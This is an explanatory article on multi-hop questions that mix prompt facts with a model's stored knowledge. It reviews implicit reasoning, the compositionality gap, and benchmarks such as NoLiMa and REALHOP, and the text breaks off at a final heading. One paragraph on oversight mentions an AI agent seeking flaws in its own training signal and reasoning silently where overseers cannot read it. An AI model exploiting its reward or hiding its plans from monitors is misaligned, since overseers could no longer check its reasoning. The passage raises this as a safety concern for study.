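# Multi-hop questions that combine context with internal knowledge: implicit reasoning in small open models and frontier models

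## What the questions ask of a model

Answering a multi-hop question requires joining two or more facts in sequence. Researchers in natural language processing have long used such questions as tests, and now use them to measure how well large language models combine pieces of knowledge. The facts may all be in the text the model reads, or the model may have to rely on what it learned in training. Ordinary use tends to involve both sources, because people tell a chatbot about their own affairs and assume it can supply the rest.

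Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Mara's sister works at the Prado", followed by the question "In which city does she work?" To answer "Madrid", a model must combine the fact in the prompt with a fact about the world, that the Prado is in Madrid. Each lookup or inference step is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts hops as the number of facts a model must integrate to reach an answer. The Prado is the bridge entity, which links the two hops but does not appear in the question.

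*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) writes each fact as a triplet, so the facts here are (Mara's sister, workplace, Prado) and (Prado, city, Madrid). The end of one triplet is the start of the next. In the paper's own example, "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", John Lennon is the bridge and Yoko Ono is the answer. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses the notation g(f(x)), where f takes Mara's sister to the Prado and g takes the Prado to Madrid.

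Counting hops needs some judgement. If the prompt said that Mara's sister is Ines and that Ines works at the Prado, the same question would have three hops. A question can also have fewer hops than it appears to. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, left out questions such as the birthday of the 17th US president. The phrase "17th US president" appears next to Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model can treat it as another name for him, which leaves only his birthday to look up.

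### Inside one forward pass

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers in a fixed order. Each layer updates the numbers, partly by drawing on other tokens in the prompt and partly by applying what the model learned in training. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token and picks one. A single trip through the stack is called a forward pass. To write another token, the model makes another pass with the token it just wrote added to the input. A standard model has a fixed number of layers. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Biran and colleagues studied have 32, and their 70-billion-parameter model has 80.

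Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model's memory is the knowledge stored in its weights, and context is the text in the prompt. Many papers call knowledge from these two sources "parametric" and "contextual" knowledge. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. Open models vary enormously in size, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters among those that Detkov and colleagues tested. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the date of a study, so which models qualify changes from year to year.

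If the model can write "Mara's sister works at the Prado, which is in" before it names the city, the Prado is already in the text and the model needs only one more lookup. This is explicit reasoning, or chain of thought. If the model is told to give the city immediately, its next token has to begin "Madrid". It must then do both lookups before it writes anything, finding the museum's location in later layers than the workplace. This is implicit reasoning, which many authors call latent reasoning.

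Researchers care about the difference partly because a model can learn a fact without drawing its consequences. Detkov and colleagues describe a model that learns that X has won the presidency. It may repeat the news correctly but fail to answer "Who is the president's spouse?", even though it knows whom X married. Deployed models constantly receive new information through prompts, tool outputs and weight updates, and this information is of limited use if they do not reason from it. In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) hoped that a user could correct a model's mistake by typing one true sentence, which only works if the model combines that sentence with what it already knows.

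The other motive is oversight. People can read written steps and notice a bad plan, but they need special tools to read a plan from a model's layers. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, reason that if models cannot join even two facts silently, the far longer reasoning behind a seriously harmful act may also have to appear in writing. They caution that an AI agent looking for flaws in its own training signal may already have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, which makes its task unlike a trivia question. Silent hops still matter when a model reasons in writing. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that if each written step covered two hops instead of one, a model could complete twice as many hops with the same amount of writing.

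### Where the facts sit

Each of the two facts can appear in the context or in the training text, which gives four arrangements. No model was trained on text about Mara, so for two of the arrangements we have to imagine that her sister's job appeared in the training text. The question is the same in every row.

| Placement | The prompt states | Memory must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Both in context | Mara's sister works at the Prado. The Prado is in Madrid. | Nothing |
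| Context then memory | Mara's sister works at the Prado. | The Prado is in Madrid. |
| Memory then context | The Prado is in Madrid. | Mara's sister works at the Prado. |
| Both in memory | Only the question | Both facts |

A mixed-source question needs at least one fact from the prompt and at least one from the model's memory. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, built a set of questions that use the fact from the prompt first. In their illustration, the prompt says that Z-man was born on earth, and the question asks for the shape of the planet he was born on. The main example of Talmor and colleagues reverses the order. The prompt says that a mammal has a belly button, the question asks whether a whale has one, and the model must supply the fact that a whale is a mammal. Huang, Vougiouklis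 and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, created a similar arrangement by taking questions that come with supporting documents and deleting the document for the first hop. They then checked whether models still answered.

Keeping a fact only in the prompt or only in the model's memory is harder than the table suggests. In the memory-then-context row, the prompt says where the Prado is, but any sizeable model already knows this, so a correct answer would not show that the model had used the prompt. A careful tester would include a fact that no training text could contain, such as that the Prado closes early today, and ask whether Mara's sister's workplace closes early. Detkov and colleagues had the same difficulty with facts in context. They gave every entity in the chain an invented name, so that memory could not help, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains with the same relations.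 They also ran a version with the real names, in which a model could use both the prompt and its memory, a case the table leaves out.

Facts in memory pose a problem because training text may already have joined them. Balesni and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning models (training them further on a small set of examples) on facts about invented married couples and their birthplaces. In another experiment, they taught the models only the first fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and relied on the models' existing knowledge of who created the language. Both facts are then in memory, so this is not a mixed-source question in the sense used here, even though the model learned them in different ways. Mixed-source questions came late to the field. According to *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), earlier work on multi-hop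 reasoning had mostly relied on memory alone.

### Three meanings of "implicit"

The word "implicit" appears in many titles in this field with at least three meanings, and results under one meaning say little about another.

In one sense, "implicit reasoning" refers to how the model answers. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that forms a series of intermediate steps and then an answer. The reasoning is explicit if the model writes the steps out as text, and implicit if they stay in its internal states. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) defines it more narrowly as composing the facts within a single forward pass, without verbalising any intermediate step.

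"Implicit" can also describe the question. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) compares its title with "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" The same steps answer both questions, but only the longer one spells them out. The paper's rule of thumb is that a question is explicit if the steps can be written using only its own words, their inflections and function words, and implicit if the steps need new content words. Mara's question is explicit, since "Where does Mara's sister work?" and "In which city is that?" add no new content words. "Does Mara's sister hear much Spanish at work?" is implicit, because the steps have to bring in a country and its language. The question remains implicit in this sense even if a model writes out its reasoning.

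Talmor and colleagues call reasoning implicit when it needs a fact that the prompt leaves out. Their "implicit reasoning" condition removes the statement that a whale is a mammal, and their "explicit reasoning" condition includes it. The model they trained, RoBERTa, only labels statements true or false. Because it writes no reasoning steps in either condition, all of its reasoning is implicit by the definition in the survey by Li and colleagues.

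A single paper can mix these meanings. In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) first define implicit reasoning as inference inside the model's hidden activations. A page later they describe it as reasoning whose links "are not directly stated", which the model must infer from background knowledge or context. That sounds more like reasoning that needs a fact missing from the prompt. From here on, "implicit reasoning" means answering with no written steps, and a "hidden-step question" is one like the question about Aristotle.

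### The compositionality gap

A model that gets Mara's question wrong may simply not know where the Prado is. To tell ignorance from a failure to join facts, researchers ask for the single facts first. Biran and colleagues, for example, have the model complete "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" before they count a failure on the combined question as a failure to combine. Ofir Press and colleagues named the resulting measure the compositionality gap and found a sizeable one in several models. As a formula:

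$$\text{compositionality gap} = \frac{N_{\text{known}} - N_{\text{joined}}}{N_{\text{known}}}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ is the number of questions for which the model gets every fact right when asked about each one separately. $N_{\text{joined}}$ is the number of those questions that it also answers correctly. If a model gets both facts right for 100 questions and answers 40 of those questions correctly, the gap is (100 − 40) / 100, or 60%.

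The size of the compositionality gap depends on its denominator, which published definitions don't always make clear. The main text of Khandelwal and Pavlick defines the gap as a proportion of examples, which could mean all of them, but the gap they plot is a proportion of the examples whose hops the model can solve. If the 100 questions above came from a test of 200, dividing by all the examples would give 30%, and dividing by the solvable ones would give 60%. The second calculation matches the formula. Venuto and Venuto use the term more broadly. They train a small network from scratch and use "compositionality gap" for its failure to combine facts it was trained on only in isolation, after it has learned to combine others.

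The formula excludes facts a model lacks, so it can be used to compare a small model with patchy knowledge to a large one. The comparison is still not quite equal, because each model is tested on a different set of questions. Cheng and colleagues filtered their context-then-memory biology questions by each model's knowledge, which left 1,090 for Llama 3.1-70B and 599 for GPT-4o-mini. A model that has learned more obscure facts also has to make more obscure combinations, which may be harder.

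### Chance and shortcuts

Any score also needs a chance level, the share of questions that blind guessing would get right. On yes/no questions, such as those of Geva and colleagues, that is about half. If a model knows both facts for each of 100 yes/no questions and answers 60 correctly, the formula gives a gap of 40%. But a model that joined the facts in 20 cases and guessed on the other 80 would also be expected to score 60, even though it failed to join the facts in 80% of cases. For the same reason, Detkov and colleagues treat 49–56% accuracy as near chance when they ask whether one point in a network lies exactly three links from another.

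A model is less likely to get an open-ended question right by luck. Greenblatt designed his questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, which makes even a modest score informative. Besides counting correct answers, Balesni and colleagues took the models that allowed it and compared how well each predicted the right city with how well it predicted a city shuffled in from another question. Where the two matched, the model had no leaning towards the right answer and had learned nothing useful about the combination.

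Beating chance in this narrow sense is the lowest bar. In the whale experiments, RoBERTa got 65.2% right with no facts in the prompt, compared with 50% for random guessing, because it already knew some of the answers. Knowing an answer outright is one kind of shortcut, a way to be right without following the hops. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) describes two more specific ones: the model may have seen the first entity and the answer together in training, or it may guess an answer that is common in general. A model that says "Madrid" for every museum in Spain gets the question about Mara's sister right, but would get it wrong if she worked at the Guggenheim in Bilbao.

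Researchers try to exclude questions that a model can answer without working through each hop. Yang and colleagues drop questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Biran and colleagues ask each question again with part of it removed. If a model still answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is", they discard the question for that model.

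## Questions that supply one fact and leave the other to memory

The best-known mixed-source questions come from *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), a test of long-text search. Such tests check whether a model can use a long prompt by hiding a sentence (the needle) in thousands of words of unrelated text (the haystack) and asking about it. If the question repeats words from the needle, the model can find the sentence by matching them. *NOLIMA*'s questions share almost no words with their needles, so the model has to supply a connecting fact from memory.

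### NoLiMa's needles

One needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model must have learned that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder question about the same needle is who has been to the state of Saxony, so the model must also have learned that Dresden is in Saxony. Yuki is an invented character, and the testers can swap in another name, so no training text contains the answer.

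The paper counts only the facts that come from memory, so it calls the Dresden question one-hop and the Saxony question two-hop. If the fact in the prompt also counted as a hop, they would be two-hop and three-hop. To avoid confusion, the tables below give the number of facts the model must recall from memory.

NoLiMa has 58 pairs of needle and question. Modarressi and colleagues placed each needle at 26 depths in five haystacks made from books, which comes to 7,540 trials for each text length, and varied the length from 250 to 32,000 tokens. They told the models to return only the answer. All 13 models came with a claimed capacity of at least 128,000 tokens. These are some of their scores, in percent:

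| Model | Up to 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 95.7 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.7 | 74.5 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.5 | 71.2 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9 | 44.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 | 44.1 | 14.2 |

These models are now old, but the effect of size is still interesting. With little text to search, even the 8-billion-parameter Llama usually made the connection. The 70-billion model did much better, and the 405-billion model only matched it. At 32,000 tokens, the largest Llama scored below the 70-billion one, and GPT-4o mini, a closed model, was level with the 8-billion one.

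The task was much harder when it required a second fact from memory. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B answered 56% of the questions that needed one fact from memory and 26% of those that needed two. When Modarressi and colleagues let it write out its reasoning first, the scores rose only to 61% and 34%. They also tested OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, on the ten hardest pairs. o1 scored 99.9% in short texts and 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. If the main obstacle had been combining the facts without writing out the steps, written reasoning should have helped more.

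### The 2026 version

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a small part of NoLiMa and extends the haystacks to a million characters, or somewhat over 200,000 tokens. In each needle, a character is either vegan or lactose intolerant, and each fact comes in two wordings. The "one-hop" questions ask who cannot eat fish-based meals or drink milk. The "two-hop" questions ask who cannot eat brandade, a salt cod dish, or drink a cappuccino. To connect Stuart the vegan with brandade, a model must recall that brandade contains fish and that vegans don't eat fish.

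The strictest score requires the model to name the right character and cite the line that holds the needle. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% on one-hop questions at every length and 93% on two-hop questions at a million characters. At that length, GPT-5 scored 94% on one-hop and 81% on two-hop questions, and GPT-4.1 scored 81% and 62%. A correct citation shows that the model found the sentence in the book, but not where it got the fact about brandade, which the book doesn't state.

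Banerjee and colleagues also ran a prompt that asks for only the answer. Four needles at four depths make only 16 trials per length, so the table gives the number correct out of 16. A dash means the text was too long for the model.

| Model | One memory fact: 10,000 characters | 100,000 | 1 million | Two memory facts: 10,000 characters | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
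| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 16 | – | 14 | 13 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 | 15 | – | 8 | 4 | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 12 | 9 | – | 6 | 2 | – |

The bottom three are open models. GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion parameters and Nemotron about 30 billion; the paper gives no size for GLM-5.2. In the shortest texts, GLM-5.2 matched the closed models when it had to recall one fact, and came within one trial of Gemini 3 Flash when it had to recall two. At a million characters, GPT-5 answered 15 of the harder questions and GLM-5.2 answered 4. GLM-5.2 therefore falls behind the closed models mostly in long texts, where there is more to search.

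Small differences in this table mean little. On the harder questions, Gemini 3 Flash got 11 right at 10,000 characters, 9 at 20,000 and 15 at 50,000, although a longer book is unlikely to have improved its knowledge of brandade. The trials are also far from independent. Half of the harder ones are about brandade and the other half about cappuccino, so a model that had never learned what brandade is could fail eight trials.

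### Whether the models wrote out steps

The answer-only prompt forbids any explanation or reasoning in the reply, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash can all reason beforehand in text that the user doesn't see. Their replies are therefore not necessarily examples of implicit reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues don't report the setting they used for this hidden reasoning, so GPT-5's near-perfect scores could come from combining the two facts implicitly or from doing so in hidden text.

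The citation prompt is less strict than it looks, because its sample reply lists the line numbers before the answer. A model that follows this format writes down where the needle is before it names the character. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did better with citations on many of the harder questions, though GPT-4o did worse.

Another version of the prompt invited up to three sentences of reasoning and dropped the citations. On average across the models, it scored 27.2 points higher than the citation prompt on questions that needed two facts from memory and 8.5 points higher on those that needed one. On the two-fact questions, GPT-5 gained 5.9 points, GLM-5.2 gained 42.3 and GPT-OSS-120B gained 68.8.

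These gains may not come only from writing out the steps, because the prompts also differ in how they treat mixed-source questions. The citation prompt tells the model to use only information from the context and to reply "NA" if the context doesn't contain the answer. Taken literally, that makes "NA" the right reply, since the book never says what is in brandade. The reasoning prompt instead says that the model may need to infer. In the shortest texts, GPT-OSS-120B got 8 of the 16 harder questions right when asked for the answer alone and only 1 when asked to cite. Following the "NA" instruction could explain some of that drop. When Banerjee and colleagues asked for both reasoning and citations, the average advantage over citations alone shrank to 12.3 points.

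### Failing to find the sentence

Several results suggest that models fail on long texts mostly because they can't find the relevant facts. In a control by Modarressi and colleagues, the question names the Semper Opera House directly, and Llama 3.3 70B had little trouble even at 32,000 tokens. In a separate set by Banerjee and colleagues, both facts are in the text, such as "Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai" and a statement that the company launched a wearable called FitBand. The question asks which wearable came from a company based in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash could join two distant facts when the question contained words to search for, and they got at least 98% right at every length up to a million characters.

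*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that changing how the network encodes the positions of words raised the NoLiMa scores of two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. Qwen3-4B improved less, from 30.6% to 38.0% at 4,000 tokens and from 4.0% to 8.3% at 32,000. This change should not teach a model any geography, so some of the original failures must have come from overlooking the needle.

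Still, search and joining are difficult to separate in NoLiMa. A sentence about an opera house looks irrelevant to a question about Dresden until the model links the two, so a model that fails to join the facts will also fail to find the needle. Banerjee and colleagues measured how remote the connection is with an ordinary search system that ranks passages by similarity of meaning. They split a million characters into about 5,730 passages. The system had to return 96 of them to be sure of including the evidence for every one-hop question, and 890 for the two-hop questions.

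Length itself may also lower accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that accuracy falls as the context grows, even when the model retrieves the evidence perfectly. NoLiMa's short texts are therefore the best test of the ability to join facts, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama's 77% on them is a better measure of that ability than its 14% at 32,000 tokens.

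### Moving the background fact into the text

A more direct check is to supply the fact that the model would otherwise have to recall. Banerjee and colleagues added a line to the book saying that brandade is made with salted cod, or that a cappuccino contains steamed milk. A model that had failed only because it lacked this knowledge should then answer correctly. GLM-5.2 answered 79% of these questions correctly, averaged over all lengths. With the same citation prompt but the ingredients left to memory, it had scored 50% at 10,000 characters and 25% at a million. Nemotron answered only 12% correctly even with both facts in the book, so missing knowledge of food can't explain its failures in this test.

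They also tried false background facts, such as a line claiming that falafel contains minced lamb, so that the correct answer according to the text is that the vegan cannot eat falafel. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% with true background facts to 69.2% with false ones. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8%, while GLM-5.2 fell only from 79% to 72%. A model that relies on its memory of falafel will get this question wrong, although relying on memory helps it with brandade.

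Arodi and colleagues varied the source of background knowledge in this way in 2023, in a test called KITMUS, in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. A typical text introduces Servin, a judge, and Kea, a baker, and then says that "he" was glad to relax after a day of deciding cases in court. Servin is fictional, so the model can learn only from the text that he is a judge. The fact that judges decide cases is background knowledge. The researchers either left this knowledge to the model's memory or repeated it in the text as well. In a third version, they invented an occupation, so that only the text could supply what the job involves.

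The systems tested did poorly until they were trained on the task itself. They could then combine a stated occupation with remembered knowledge about it, but even the best had difficulty when the background knowledge was new and came only from the text. One would expect the opposite if using remembered knowledge were always the harder part. The systems were built to resolve pronouns and were much smaller than today's chatbots, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

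### Taking a document away

Huang and colleagues took the questions for their document-deletion test from MuSiQue, a set of two- to four-hop questions with up to 20 documents each. To check whether a model could supply the deleted fact from memory, they asked it the first-hop question without any documents. They report accuracy before and after removing the first document for two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 XL. The table shows the percentages for two-hop questions.

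| Model and method | Does not know the missing fact | Knows the missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, answer only | 26.0 → 20.8 | 33.6 → 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, written reasoning | 40.3 → 14.8 | 40.2 → 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on MuSiQue | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.5 → 52.2 |
| Flan-T5 XL 3B | 53.8 → 39.1 | 51.1 → 46.8 |

The top right cell is weak evidence of silent mixed-source reasoning. Qwen lost almost no accuracy when it had to replace the document with its own knowledge, but it also kept most of its accuracy on questions where it did not know the missing fact. Most of its correct answers therefore cannot have depended on that fact.

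The fine-tuned model gives better evidence. With a document missing, it lost 27.7 points when it hadn't memorized the fact and 5.3 when it had. With all the documents, it did slightly worse on the questions it could cover from memory, so those questions weren't simply easier. Flan-T5 XL shows a similar but smaller difference. Small models seem able to use a remembered fact in place of a missing document, at least sometimes. With written reasoning, Qwen lost 25.5 points when it hadn't memorized the fact and 10.2 when it had.

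A model that answers correctly with neither the document nor the knowledge is more likely to be guessing from the remaining documents than remembering the whole answer. With no documents at all, Qwen2.5 7B got 8.3% of the MuSiQue questions right and Flan-T5 XL got 3.1%. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest of 13 models with 80 million to 14.7 billion parameters, at 10.9%. Guessing is more plausible because the last document in the chain still contains the answer. If the sentence about Mara's sister were removed but a document still said that the Prado is in Madrid, "Madrid" would be a sensible guess for the city where she works. Huang and colleagues found that removing the first document hardly changed Qwen's attention to the last one.

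The removed fact matters even less in longer chains. On four-hop questions, the fine-tuned Qwen's score rose from 56.2% to 57.2% when a document whose content it didn't know was removed. Like the citation prompt above, the instructions also discouraged the models from combining context with memory, since they told them to answer using only the provided search results.

### When a correct answer needs less than the whole chain

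Larger and newer models are no more dependent on the full set of documents. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on existing multi-hop benchmarks. For each question a model answered correctly, they removed one needed piece of evidence at a time and measured how often the model then got it wrong. This share, which they call the behavioural necessity rate, would be 100% if every correct answer depended on every piece of evidence.

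On MuSiQue it was 27.4%, averaged over the three models. It was even lower on two other popular sets of multi-hop questions, at 16.6% for HotpotQA and 17.0% for 2WikiMultiHopQA. The losses that did occur came from removing needed evidence rather than from removing text in general. On MuSiQue the models scored 87.4% with the full text, 87.3% after Tao and colleagues cut a similar amount of irrelevant text, and 65.4% after they cut needed evidence.

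A low rate is a problem for anyone measuring reasoning over documents, but it is harder to interpret for mixed-source questions. If a model reads that Mara's sister works at the Prado and still answers "Madrid" when the document about the Prado's location is removed, it has bypassed a document by combining the context with its own knowledge, as a mixed-source question requires. The rate counts that answer the same way as a guess or an answer recalled entirely from memory.

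Tao and colleagues rebuilt the questions in stages, so they can separate some of these causes. In a sample of 73 MuSiQue questions, the original versions had a necessity rate of 23.3%. Rewriting the needed facts with invented names, as Detkov and colleagues did to guard against memory, raised the rate to 57.9%. The rewriting also split some facts into several statements, so memory may not explain the whole increase. With the rewritten facts, the models still recovered the answer after about two in five removals.

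To block guesses, Tao and colleagues then added complete rival chains. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is at West Museum. A reader who loses track of the son can no longer get the answer by picking the only museum mentioned. With these rivals, the rate reached 91.3%. On the full set of 790 rebuilt questions, it was 94.4%. The models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of questions correctly when they had everything they needed, and about two-thirds of their wrong answers named the end of a rival chain.

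The near-perfect scores in long texts also may not hold when the texts contain rival chains. The FitBand facts were easy to pick out because the surrounding sentences looked nothing like them. Tao and colleagues hid their chains, along with rival chains, in documents of 11,000 to 575,000 tokens and tested 16 models at their highest reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5% and Kimi K2.6 26.1%. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the errors, because all the facts were in the text. Nor does having to answer without writing out the reasoning, because the models could write at any length.

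Mixed-source questions can't use REALHOP's fix unchanged, because a model has no memorized facts about invented names. NoLiMa instead invents the person and keeps the opera house real, much as Balesni and colleagues trained models on chains of one invented fact and one real one. This ensures that the model needs the sentence in the prompt, but it may still be able to answer without recalling the fact from memory.

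The brandade questions show why. Each book contains one inserted sentence about a character's diet, and the question asks which character cannot eat something. A model that doesn't know what brandade is could still answer correctly by looking for anyone with a dietary restriction and finding Stuart, who is vegan. The same guess works for the cappuccino. Adding a character with a nut allergy would make the guess unreliable, because the model would need to know what is in the dish to choose between that character and Stuart.

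## The same chains with the facts in the prompt, in memory, or in both

The tests described so far differ in their questions, texts and models, so comparing their scores can't show how much harder it is to join remembered facts than facts in a prompt. Detkov and colleagues used a single kind of question to test open models with every fact in the prompt, with every fact left to memory, and with every fact available from both. They switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the models had to answer without writing out any steps.

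### How the chains are built

The questions come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between entities. Detkov and colleagues chose 30 kinds of link that have a single value, such as director, founder, father and birth year. A program builds each chain by starting at a popular entity and following links at random for one to six hops. "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" has two hops, and asking for the birth year of the director's father would make it three. There are 200 chains of each length.

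Two rules remove shortcuts. The first drops a chain if Wikidata directly links two of its non-adjacent entities. The second drops a chain if an entity appears in the name of an earlier one, as Oxford does in "University of Oxford". These rules are looser than the one used by Yang and colleagues, who excluded a question if its first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. Two entities can appear together on many web pages without being linked in Wikidata, so some correct answers from memory may come from remembered associations.

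For the memory condition, the researchers first ask the model about each fact separately and drop any chain that contains a fact it doesn't know. In the context condition, the prompt gives the facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains. The decoys prevent a model from answering by picking the entity at the end of the only chain. A model that could recognise the ends of chains but not follow them would be right about one time in 17, or 6%.

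### Accuracy as the chains grow

The published Wikidata results cover DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three of the 15 models. At two hops, all three answered every question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37–64% when they had to recall the facts. Their compositionality gap, the share of pairs of facts they knew but failed to join, was 36–63%.

A simple model helps to interpret the longer chains. Suppose each join succeeds with the same probability $q$, whatever happened at the others. A chain of $k$ hops has $k-1$ joins, so

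$$\text{accuracy at } k \text{ hops} = q^{\,k-1}$$

Two hops involve one join, so the measured accuracy is $q$. The table compares the predictions from the lowest and highest two-hop scores with the models' measured accuracy, all in percent.

| Hops | Predicted if q = 37% | Predicted if q = 64% | Measured, facts in memory | Kimi, facts in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 64 | 37–64 | 100 |
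| 4 | 5 | 26 | 12 or less | 81 |
| 5 | 2 | 17 | 12 or less | 58 |
| 6 | 1 | 11 | 2–6 | 29 |

The model that scored 64% at two hops should have reached 26% at four, but none got above 12%. If its first join still worked 64% of the time, the next two each worked at most about 43% of the time. Later joins therefore seem harder than the first, perhaps because each join uses some of the network's layers and leaves fewer for the next. At the low end, the predicted 5% at four hops is compatible with the results. The scores of 2–6% at six hops are low enough that lucky guesses could account for much of them.

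A constant $q$ fits the prompt results even worse. Kimi got 100% at two hops and 99% at three, so a constant $q$ would predict about 98% at six, but it scored 29%. Dividing each score by the one before it gives 99% for the third hop, 82% for the fourth, 72% for the fifth and 50% for the sixth. DeepSeek was at chance by five hops and Nemotron by six.

Some of this decline may come from the amount of text, since seventeen two-hop chains contain 34 facts and seventeen six-hop chains contain 102. A six-hop question therefore requires the model to search through more facts as well as combine more of them.

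### Random graphs

In another test by Detkov and colleagues with all the facts in the prompt, the models already fail at two hops. A program generates graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links. Each graph has 50 to 60 nodes, with an average of three neighbours per node. The labels are random pairs of letters, and the prompt lists the links in the form "AB-CD, YE-LY". The questions are about nodes whose shortest route from a starting node is exactly one, two or three hops.

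DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly named a neighbour of the starting node in 99–100% of cases, but a node two hops away in only 9–40% and a node three hops away in 12–24%. When asked to list every node at a given distance, they got 71–100% of the lists right at one hop and at most 12% at two or more hops. They counted even the immediate neighbours correctly in only 43–69% of cases. The other 12 models, which range from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, followed the same pattern.

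The scores for naming a node are weaker than they look because a random label is often correct. In a graph of this size and density, about eight nodes are two hops from a typical starting node and about 13 are three hops away. A random guess would be right about 14% of the time at two hops and 25% at three. By that estimate, none of the three models beat guessing at three hops, and the weakest did worse than guessing at two hops.

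The models did badly here, although they followed chains of up to three hops among decoys with at least 94% accuracy. The amount of text can't be the main reason. A graph has about 75 to 90 links, and Kimi correctly answered 58% of the five-hop Wikidata questions, whose prompts contain a similar number of facts (85).

A more likely reason is that the graph branches. A Wikidata question names the relation to follow at each step, and that relation leads to one entity. In the graph, the starting node has several neighbours, and the question doesn't specify which to take. The model must choose one, move to a neighbour of that node, and check that it hasn't reached the starting node or another of the start's immediate neighbours. To list or count the nodes, it has to do this for every route at once. The links also have no direction, so the model must be able to look up "AB-CD" from either end.

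*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used graphs that avoid most of this branching. Several branches of equal length leave a central node. The prompt names the node at the far end of one branch, and the model must name the first node on that branch after the center. A model working back from the end has only one possible next node at each step. Qwen3-8B beat chance on branches up to three nodes long. GPT-5.4, a closed frontier model in early 2026, did so up to five nodes with its hidden reasoning switched off, and up to seven when the prompt included worked examples.

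These depths are closer to the results for Wikidata chains than to those for random graphs, which supports the branching explanation. However, Xu and colleagues use a lower standard than Kimi's 81% at four hops, because they count a depth as solved if the model does detectably better than chance with at least one of five branch counts. Their results also suggest that depth itself makes the task harder, since without examples the models failed on a graph of only 13 nodes with two branches of six nodes each, but solved larger graphs with shorter branches.

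Models can also fail to follow a single chain. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two-hop chains with made-up names, such as a species, its genus and the family the genus belongs to. Adding one decoy chain halved the probability that Llama 2 7B gave to the right answer, leaving the model guessing between the ends of the two chains. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also failed. *Physics of Language Models* tested base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions. Most of them, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters, stayed near chance on two-hop questions about facts in the prompt.

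Size does not fully explain these failures. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 prompts with one decoy chain each, it could follow the right chain among as many as five. The model was already large enough to join the two facts, but before fine-tuning it had not learned to do so reliably. They also trained a three-layer network from scratch and saw how it joins the facts. The first layer attaches to each entity the one before it, the second finds the bridge entity, and the third uses the bridge to find the answer. This method handles one hop per layer after the first, so $k$ hops need $k+1$ layers. Theoretical work they cite shows that the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of $k$, but their network did not learn the method that uses fewer layers.

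### What having both sources adds

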